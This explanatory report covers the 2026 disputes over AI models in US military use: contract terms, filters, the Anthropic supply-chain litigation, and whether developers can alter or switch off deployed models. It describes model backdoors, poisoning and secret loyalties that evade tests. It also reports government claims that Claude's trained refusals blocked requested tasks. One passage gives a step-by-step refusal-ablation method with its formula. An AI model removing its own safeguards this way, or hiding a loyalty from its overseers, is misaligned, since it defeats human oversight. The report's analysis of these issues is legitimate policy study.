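OpenAI's classified deployment leaves the developer with much more control. Its terms, published on February 28, 2026, set three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI also said it would not supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". It expects the cloud-only design and its control of the safety stack, including "running and updating classifiers", to let it verify independently that the military stays within the red lines.

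OpenAI can't verify anything unless someone there learns what the classifiers find, which nobody at Anthropic could do with Claude Gov. For this, OpenAI presumably relies on its security-cleared staff, whom the agreement keeps "in the loop".

Neither OpenAI nor the government has disclosed how classifier updates enter the classified network. A new classifier is a model with its own weights, so someone has to move a file across a boundary meant to keep unapproved software out. The government might test each update first, and could then delay or reject it. Or it might approve the safety stack once and let OpenAI's cleared engineers change it from inside the network. "Full discretion" would mean much more under the second procedure, but the matrix would look the same under either.

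The published contract language lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI controls filters that might block a lawful request. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but the published excerpt has no rule for a disagreement over a blocked request. The redacted "System Oversight" section may contain one.

Some of the red lines also depend on rules that the government can change. The weapons clause applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpt cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but gives no date for the general reference to "Department policy".

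Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* argues that the government regards some mass domestic surveillance as legal, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considers such surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. On March 2, OpenAI announced added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

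OpenAI presented its terms as stronger than those of rivals that had cut back their guardrails and relied on usage policies. This is a reasonable description of Claude Gov's filters, but it omits the safety training that Claude Gov kept. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the district court described. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customer, and neither company's contract is fully public.

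### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

A customer that can't retrain a model can still ask for different training in the contract. The Pentagon did so with OpenAI, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A contract document labeled P00003, which the outlet obtained through its records lawsuit, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to an expanded version P00003 in a separate document signed on February 6, 2026.

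The outlet had good reason to treat the clause as final. It had requested only executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date.

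OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if an older version of the contract, since replaced, had included the phrase.

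According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed, even briefly. The February 6 signature doesn't settle this, because a draft and a final text could both carry the label P00003. The February 27 version keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it. Releasing the executed P00003 would probably answer the question.

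The phrase may also mean less than it seems to, because a model can be trained to refuse less while classifiers still examine its inputs and outputs. A targeting staff would have little use for the consumer version of ChatGPT, which declined to help prioritize drone strikes on enemy fighters. Claude Gov accepted material that the commercial Claude might refuse, but it kept its safety training and a usage policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, however, thought the phrase likely referred to "little or no safeguards".

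### Google's reported terms

Google amended its Pentagon contract in April 2026 to allow classified work. The news site The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) repeated this without confirming it. Axios' own source confirmed only the "all lawful use" term.

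Google itself confirmed less, telling Bloomberg that it had amended the contract and that the deal included API access (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). In a statement to Reuters, Google defended providing access to commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", and did not mention adjustable filters. The Google contracts that The Intercept obtained contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the government had not yet released the classified amendment.

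Google's reported duty to set its filters as the government directs is plausible, but the only public evidence for it is one unnamed person's account. If that account is accurate, Google operates the filters and the government can direct their settings, whereas OpenAI's published terms give both powers to OpenAI. The wording Reuters reported doesn't make clear whether Google would choose the settings once, at installation, or change them whenever a military office complained.

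Google's reported usage terms are also softer than OpenAI's. They state that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, while OpenAI's added surveillance language uses "shall not". Google's terms also state that it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

### What holding the weights adds

A government with the weights can remove refusals without asking anyone. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it answers the kinds of requests it used to turn down. There is also a more direct method. In many open-weight chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. An engineer runs one set of prompts that the model refuses and another that it answers, averages the activations for each set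 and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction *r*. Software then replaces each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*

This deletes the part of *h* that points along *r*. The edited model answers many of the requests it would have refused, often with little loss of other abilities. An engineer can make the same change permanent by editing the weights. Neither change is possible through an ordinary API, which returns text while the activations stay on the host's machines.

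Understanding the model is much harder. Billions of numbers in the file jointly produce each behavior, and the same numbers contribute to many others, so no one can look up an entry for "refuse questions about nerve agents" and delete it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Custody of the weights doesn't solve the black-box problem, so an open-weight model on a government server is opaque too.

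Even a model's owner finds out what it does mainly by testing it. Claude Gov's testers used prompts that imitated real tasks and compared the answers with those of other models and of people. Such tests reveal only behavior that the prompts bring out, so they may miss rare faults and anything someone hid in the model.

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing questions about explosives may also make it less careful about other subjects, so the government has to repeat its tests after each change. A government that downloaded the weights usually has neither the original developer's training data nor the staff who built the model.

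Having the weights also doesn't give the government the legal right to modify them. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, analyzes the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance on the intellectual property rights it needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems over their lifetimes. If a license covers running a model but not modifying it, the government could have the weights on its own servers and still need the developer's permission to fine-tune them.

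## Can a developer alter or switch off a model the military is using?

A developer that hosts a model can change it or switch it off within hours. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its newest models for every customer after an order from the US government. A developer has less control over a static copy on a classified network. Anthropic swore that it could neither alter nor shut down the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was using, and government lawyers, who had reason to dispute this, offered no evidence against it. The developer still trains each new version and can stop supplying them. But when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, Claude kept running on classified networks for months, and the Pentagon took more than six months to replace most of it.

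| Arrangement | Can the developer alter the running model? | Can it switch the model off? | What happens if it ends supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted service | Yes | Yes, within hours | Use stops when access does |
| Vendor-operated classified service | Filters, yes; weights, only through a new version | Perhaps, by setting the filters to block everything | The model may stay in place, but someone else has to run the filters |
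| Contractor-hosted static copy | No | No, though it could try to withdraw the license | The copy keeps running and gets older |
| Government-held weights | No | No | The copy keeps running and gets older |

### Michael's memorandum and Anthropic's reply

Most of the evidence about altering a deployed model comes from two lawsuits. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term, and the company refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual procedures. The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Challenges under one of them go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there and in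 California. Both courts had to consider what a developer can do to a model that the Pentagon already has.

The government's technical case was a four-page memorandum of March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a black box, controlled by a hostile party, that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record did not explain, even in outline, what the backdoors might be or how Anthropic could disable a deployed model.

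Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration that deployed models are static and can't degrade or change on their own. Ramasamy wrote that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut them down. To change anything, according to the declaration, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

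It is technically plausible that a developer could alter or switch off a model the military is using. To change a running copy, the developer would need a network connection to the servers and the credentials to use it, and Claude Gov ran on closed networks that other companies operated. The weights file doesn't provide another way in, because it is only numbers until someone's software loads it. A developer might also supply the software that runs the model, and a dishonest one could hide an expiry date or a fault in it. Programmers know how to inspect software for such problems, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading a trillion weights.

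Michael's account of drift doesn't fit a static copy, since nobody feeds new data into its weights. But engineers also use "drift" for the real problem of the world changing while the model stays the same. A model trained before a navy launches a new class of ship won't have information about the ship unless an application supplies it. This problem gets worse the longer a military goes without an update, which is a reason to take new versions from the developer more often.

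The black-box argument is the strongest of the three because it doesn't require the developer to have access to the model after delivery. If a developer trained something harmful into the weights, every copy would contain it, including copies on air-gapped networks.

### What the California court found

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She wrote that the government had backed away from the main part of its risk assessment, which had assumed that the company had backdoor access to its deployed models. She also wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access."

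The government had begun to back away from this claim within weeks of the memorandum. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, dated March 24, left this out and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summary judgment stage, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a deliberately corrupted new version.

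Lin's finding is good evidence, but it has limits. She decided the case without a trial, so nobody cross-examined Ramasamy in court. She used Ramasamy's declaration only as background on how the technology works, and wrote that her conclusion didn't depend on it. But the government itself relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing. The finding also applies only to Claude as the Pentagon had deployed it, and can't be extended to a model that its developer hosts.

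Lin did not rule out that a developer could poison a model before delivery, or find that the Pentagon's tests would catch it. She wrote that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection "if they wanted to". But she objected that the government had given no reason to suspect Anthropic in particular and had not explained why testing each new model would be inadequate. Neither side's evidence addressed the scientific question of whether testing can find deliberate sabotage.

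Much of the rest of her order concerns whether officials believed their own warning. The Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The department had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth had threatened to obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. On March 4, two days after describing an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, "I think we are very close here". This is strong evidence that officials didn't expect sabotage, but it doesn't show whether sabotage would work.

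The legal result depended on how 10 U.S.C. § 3252 defines a supply-chain risk, which is the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto". Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly states its terms and refuses to change them. She also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures.

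### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The second designation, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which was much more receptive to the government's case. In the court's *Order* (2026) of April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

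The court also asked both sides whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them or their updates. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had treated the same factual premise as decisive, and predicted that the technical rationale for this designation would also fail if the appeals court read the record as she had. Jones Walker gave too little weight to the word "before", because a court could accept everything Ramasamy swore about deployed copies and still find that Anthropic had a great deal of influence over the next copy it delivered.

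At the argument on May 19, two of the judges seemed more worried about the technology than about Anthropic's access to it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are fair, but they apply to every large language model. Unpredictability is also different from control by the developer, and in a sense its opposite, because a developer that can't predict its model can't steer it precisely.

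The court ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. The most detailed public account of its technical reasoning is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned summary that quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic had told the court it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

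The two courts' descriptions of the technology are therefore compatible. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or switch off the copy already running, while the D.C. Circuit considered the whole series of copies and found that Anthropic shaped each one. An armed force can decline an update, but if it keeps declining, it will be left with an old model while its adversaries use newer ones.

The rulings differed mostly because the statutes did, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. Section 4713, the broader statute, covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data ..." a product so as to deny its function, among other harms. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, the majority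 read "manipulate" to mean only skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Neither word requires a bad motive, so a developer that openly builds a product to refuse certain tasks could be a supply-chain risk. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limited its meaning to subversive acts carried out by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. CCIA shares her view, but it had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

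Henderson's argument is stronger if the aim is to identify which suppliers are dangerous. Every developer trains its models to do some things and refuse others, so a definition that covers this kind of influence also covers OpenAI and Google. Replacing Claude with another company's model leaves the Pentagon just as dependent on someone else's training. The majority answered a different complaint, that the Pentagon should have tried something less drastic. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than investigate every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

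On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That record is suggestive, but the sample is small. In the meantime, the section 4713 designation remains in force, while the one Lin reviewed does not.

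### Switching off a hosted model

Late on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic shut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. Mythos 5 was available to organizations that Anthropic had vetted, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for everyone else. Both were hosted, so Anthropic could turn them off without asking customers to do anything.

Masnick (2026) reported on the technology policy blog Techdirt that the Trump administration had placed export controls on two Anthropic models. The administration acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted it to a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as a directive to halt foreign use, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for about 18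 days.

The order was about foreigners, but everyone lost access, probably because the host couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. A host knows a customer's account and payment details, but it may not know the nationality of each person who types a prompt, and US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. If a company can't separate permitted users from forbidden ones by Friday night, turning the service off is the safest way to comply. Even the organizations Anthropic had vetted for Mythos 5 lost access.

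No military user is publicly known to have lost access. Anthropic could not alter or switch off the Pentagon's static copies of Claude, which the department was already removing. GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini at the time. The most likely exception is the National Security Agency, which was reportedly using an earlier Mythos model by April. It isn't publicly known whether the agency had moved to Mythos 5 by June.

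The 18-day shutoff was also less disruptive than it sounds, because few customers had had time to build anything on the two affected models, and customers could go back to the older Claude models they had been using the week before. A military that had spent a year connecting its planning software to one hosted model would be worse off, particularly if its applications couldn't switch to another.

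The episode is good evidence that a hosted model can become unavailable within hours and stay unavailable for weeks. It is weaker evidence that a developer would cut off a military customer on its own initiative, because Anthropic was complying with a government order. The risk to the Pentagon may be modest, since it belongs to the government that issued the order and could have asked for an exemption. America's allies have more reason to worry, because an American order to halt foreign use would apply directly to a British or Polish command that used a US company's hosted model. An air-gapped copy in the command's own facility would keep running, although the same order could block its next update.

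### Other ways to stop a model

The companies that operate a static copy of a model can switch it off, but the developer can't. For Claude on classified networks, Amazon Web Services ran the cloud and Palantir ran the platform, so either could have stopped the service. A government that worries only about the developer may be overlooking these operators.

A developer that cannot alter or shut off a model remotely can still try to enforce its contract. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Gov were not technically enforced, but the company could have accused a contractor of breaking the license and demanded that it stop. The contractor would then have had to choose between Anthropic, its supplier, and the government, its largest customer. Enforcing a contract is slower and less certain than a remote shutdown, and the government could respond by seeking a court order or invoking the Defense Production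 Act.

Michael's fear of a shutdown seems to have grown out of a conversation in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop the use, and nobody disputed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

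Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a phone call to a vendor could take too long in combat. That delay would come from the contract. If a commander had ignored the contract, Claude Gov would have worked as before, unless its training led it to refuse.

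A developer that operates a classified service can restrict the use of its model through technical controls as well as its contract. Under its published terms, OpenAI controls the classifiers around its models, and it could stop every request by setting their blocking threshold to zero. The weights would still be on the government-approved cloud, but users would get only refusals. The cloud operator might be able to route requests around the classifiers, and the government could revoke the clearances of the engineers who run them. Both responses would take time, and OpenAI's contract might not permit bypassing the classifiers.

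There is no public evidence that OpenAI has considered altering or switching off a model the military is using, and doing so would probably end its defense business. But the technical side of the dispute began with Michael's warning about interference during an operation, and if OpenAI's terms cover ChatGPT in Maven, the dispute has left the Pentagon with a developer better able to interfere.

### How long replacing Claude took

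The government decided to leave Anthropic after the company refused a contract term. Anthropic didn't cut off the Pentagon's access, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted to. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that time. Since Anthropic had no role in running Claude Gov, these services presumably meant technical support and permission to keep using the copies already in place.

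Civilian agencies moved much faster. On February 27 the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, announced that it would immediately suspend Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Department of Homeland Security prepared to block it at the firewall. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available on the Treasury's systems.

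| Date in 2026 | Days since the break | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump orders agencies to stop; the first civilian agencies block Claude |
| March 5 | 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| March 6 | 7 | Claude is gone from the Treasury's systems |
| September 1 | 186 | The 180 days run out |
| September 10 | 195 | Michael says about 90% of classified work has moved |
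| September 30 | 215 | Michael's target for the rest |

Civilian staff could presumably go back to other tools without much trouble, since many of them had used Claude as a general assistant. At the Pentagon, Claude was part of Maven and other systems that people relied on in operations. Changing which model an application calls can take a programmer a few minutes, but adapting the application to the new model takes longer. Developers have to rewrite instructions that worked well with Claude, check that agents still use their tools correctly, and compare the new model's answers with Claude's. Using the new model on a classified network may also require a new authorization.

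Finding all the copies takes time as well. Defense contractors had built Claude into their own products to varying degrees. The D.C. Circuit remarked on the difficulty of examining every contractor's use, which suggests that the Pentagon had no complete list. An office might not know that a tool it bought from one company depended on another company's model.

The litigation seems to have done little to slow the move. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her court, but two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to temporarily block the section 4713 designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That designation remained in effect, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude. Lin's order also didn't require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products, and she wrote that it was free to choose its suppliers.

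By Michael's figures, the Pentagon narrowly missed its own deadline. He didn't say what the 90% was a percentage of. If he was counting users, Maven alone, with more than 100,000, could account for most of the progress, and the last 10% might consist of many small programs that are each hard to change. If he was counting programs, the remainder could include a few large ones. As of early December, the Pentagon hadn't publicly confirmed that it had finished.

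Removing the model also doesn't remove everything it produced. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers in the California case said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. They also said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. These statements covered only the designation that Lin later set aside, and the Pentagon could impose stricter rules by other means. But code that Claude wrote before the break is probably still running in military systems, and nobody has proposed removing it.

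If Claude had been a vendor-hosted service and Anthropic had wanted to leave on February 27, Maven's users could have lost the model that evening. Instead, they had a static copy and kept using it until a replacement was ready, though the copy grew outdated in the meantime. If the Pentagon accepted no new versions after the break, anyone still using Claude in September had a model at least six months behind, plus however long it had taken to reach the classified network.

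The 2026 dispute didn't test what happens when a developer leaves abruptly and against the government's wishes, because Anthropic offered to cooperate and the government set the schedule. If a developer revoked its license overnight, the static copy would still work, but its legal status would be in doubt, and the contractor might shut it down on its lawyers' advice before any technical problem made that necessary.

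## Should the developer keep a say over military use?

Even some of the Pentagon's supporters accept that a developer may refuse to sell to the military, and Anthropic accepts that it shouldn't direct operations. They disagree about whether a developer should be able to set contractual limits that bind the military after the sale. The case for allowing this is fairly good when the limits are few, public and agreed in advance, but much weaker when the developer can also enforce them during an operation. Concern about coups complicates the choice, because it is a reason to distrust both officials who use military AI without outside limits and the companies that build it.

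### "All lawful purposes"

The Pentagon describes its position as "one fundamental principle": the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes, and a vendor may not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, 2026). Secretary Hegseth had been blunter a week earlier, vowing that Big Tech's "ideological whims" would never hold American troops hostage (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026).

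One argument against giving the developer a say is that it is less accountable to the public than the government is. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and courts can punish soldiers who break the law, but the public has no comparable control over a chief executive's views on warfare. On this view, a company that blocks a use officials have lawfully chosen is replacing their judgment with its own.

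Military uses are often "lawful" only because Congress hasn't dealt with them. The main US limits on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the department on June 5 to rewrite it. The accountability argument is strong when elected legislators have decided what the military may do, but weaker when the Pentagon writes its own rules. The two disputed limits on Claude Gov are also hard to describe as an intrusion, because the Pentagon bought it with both in its terms and used it for nearly a year before demanding their removal.

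The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more careful version of the case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates operational uncertainty even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, against fifteen for Anthropic. The government still won, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning was similar to the institute's. The court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute over one overseas operation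 had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

A different contract would remove only some of this uncertainty. With a static copy, a commander's doubts in mid-operation would come mostly from the model's trained refusals and ordinary mistakes, which an "all lawful purposes" clause would not change. A written limit is also more predictable than most of a language model's behavior, because a planner can read it beforehand. Thayer's argument is stronger for cases near the edge of a limit, where the two sides read the same words differently. It is strongest for hosted models, because the developer could act on its own reading without waiting for a court.

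### What a developer knows

Amodei said that Anthropic's two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The company defended each exception for different reasons.

The argument about weapons concerns reliability. In a February statement, Amodei wrote that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, because it has tested the model heavily and hears about faults from many kinds of customers. But it knows much less about combat, and Anthropic couldn't see any of the prompts sent to Claude Gov.

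Knowing a product's limits also gives the developer a reason to warn the buyer, but not a right to forbid uses. An aircraft manufacturer publishes the speeds and loads beyond which an airframe may fail, and an air force that exceeds them in an emergency does so at its own risk. Anthropic's best reply is that people near a target share the risk without having accepted it. That justifies more than a warning, but only while the models are unreliable. Amodei's statement allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defense, so the company was apparently not claiming a permanent veto.

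The developer has no special expertise on surveillance. Amodei argued from democratic values, and the company has the right to hold out for them because any business is free to turn down work. Google used that freedom in 2018, when it withdrew from Project Maven, the program behind today's Maven Smart System, after thousands of employees protested. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir quickly took over the contract. Google's refusal kept its own staff out of the work but didn't stop it. A single company's limits probably can't do much more than this unless its rivals hold to the same ones.

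OpenAI chose to keep the model in the cloud and run the classifiers itself, so that enforcing its red lines would not depend on trusting the customer. The company soon had to amend the deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". This cloud arrangement is a better way to enforce limits than a usage policy that nobody can check, but it also gives a developer exactly the power that worries Thayer. The Pentagon's switch to OpenAI is therefore difficult to explain if operational uncertainty was the main concern.

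Enforcement is also harder than OpenAI suggests, because the text a classifier examines may reveal little about its purpose. A request to match a list of names against phone locations could look the same whether the people are in Tehran or Texas. A request to rank targets might not show whether a person will approve each strike. Filters can catch blatant violations, but in difficult cases someone at the company has to learn what the operation is for, which puts the developer much closer to the chain of command than Anthropic ever was.

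### Leaving the decision to the state

Some critics of the Pentagon don't want developers to decide either. Heidy Khlaaf, in remarks to The Intercept that the AI Now Institute republished, objected to contracts under which AI companies forecast the risks of their own products for the military. She called this a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", and wanted independent assessment instead. She was criticizing self-reported risk rather than usage limits, but her objection also applies to those limits, because a company that shouldn't assess its own model is also poorly placed to decide which lethal uses are safe enough.

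Public assessment of military AI is only beginning. The 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defense bills, that the act sets no performance thresholds and defines "major" as having at least 500 users a year, so a very powerful tool with a few dozen users could escape the requirement. The department would also do the assessing itself, whereas Khlaaf asked for independent assessment. If developers gave up their limits on military use today, then for at least a year nobody outside the chain of command would have checked whether a model was fit for a given use.

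Toh and Mullins would go further and rebuild the government's own capacity to develop, maintain and oversee AI, starting with the data systems that models draw on. They trace the government's dependence on vendors to decades of outsourcing that began well before language models. They would still buy commercial technology where it makes sense, and they accept that public expertise costs more at first. But Pentagon ownership doesn't guarantee the democratic control they want. A military that builds its own tools can hide them from Congress at least as easily as it can hide a contract, and no supplier could object.

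Wei and Shu, who propose that states own the software around replaceable commercial models, list five ways a supplier can constrain an army without commanding it. The supplier can build in refusals, change versions, threaten to withdraw, or keep records that the customer can't see. The fifth is that staff get used to what the model will and won't do, and stop asking for anything else. None of these requires bad intentions. For procurement, Wei and Shu suggest testing whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification. The arms maker Lockheed Martin claimed to pass something like this test in March, when it told reporters that it depended on no single language-model vendor and expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude. The Pentagon did not pass, since it took more than six months to move most of its classified work.

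This design protects the state from a supplier's pressure, and for the same reason it leaves the developer almost no say. If software sends each refused request to another model, the most permissive supplier sets the limit for everyone. Wei and Shu would add human reviewers at set points and a rule that no model's output can trigger an attack directly. Those constraints are sensible, but the officials who control the state's software can loosen them, and the paper proposes no mechanism to prevent that.

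### Coups and secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers the possibility that the people in charge are the danger. Seizing a country has always required many helpers, because soldiers have to follow the orders and officials have to keep the government running. Coups fail when enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle, and a head of state with a fully obedient military AI might not need anyone's consent.

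Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are equally worried about developers. A company's leaders, or a few insiders, could train a model to secretly serve them while behaving normally in tests. If armed forces then adopted the model widely, they would be using a system with a hidden loyalty to those people. AI systems that help to train their successors could pass the loyalty on, so it might outlast the people who put it there.

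People who mainly fear misuse by officials have reason to favor a vendor-run system, because they want an outside party that can see misuse and refuse to serve it. That arrangement gives the developer continued access after delivery, so people who mainly fear developers have reason to favor copies under government control.

| Arrangement | Outside check on officials | Developer's opportunity to serve itself |
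|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted service | Developer can block requests or end access | Training, every later change and the live filters |
| Vendor-operated classified service | Developer's filters and cleared staff, as far as the contract allows | Training, new versions and the live filters |
| Contractor-hosted static copy | Trained refusals, the contract and the contractor's staff | Training before each delivery |
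| Government-held weights | Trained refusals, until the government removes them | Training, unless the government did it |

A government that takes the weights in-house and retrains away the refusals removes almost all of the outside check on its use of the model, but escapes only the developer's later interference. Any secret loyalty already trained into the weights comes with them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recommends open weights to governments because no vendor's policy can take them away. That is true, but it also means no vendor could withdraw the model from leaders using it to carry out a coup.

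This doesn't make vendor hosting the safe option. A developer is a useful check only if it is willing to refuse and can survive the consequences. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, another company might well keep quiet. The coup scenarios also assume AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, whereas the systems in Maven help people choose targets and plan operations, and armed forces still need those people.

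Several of the remedies that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose work against both dangers:

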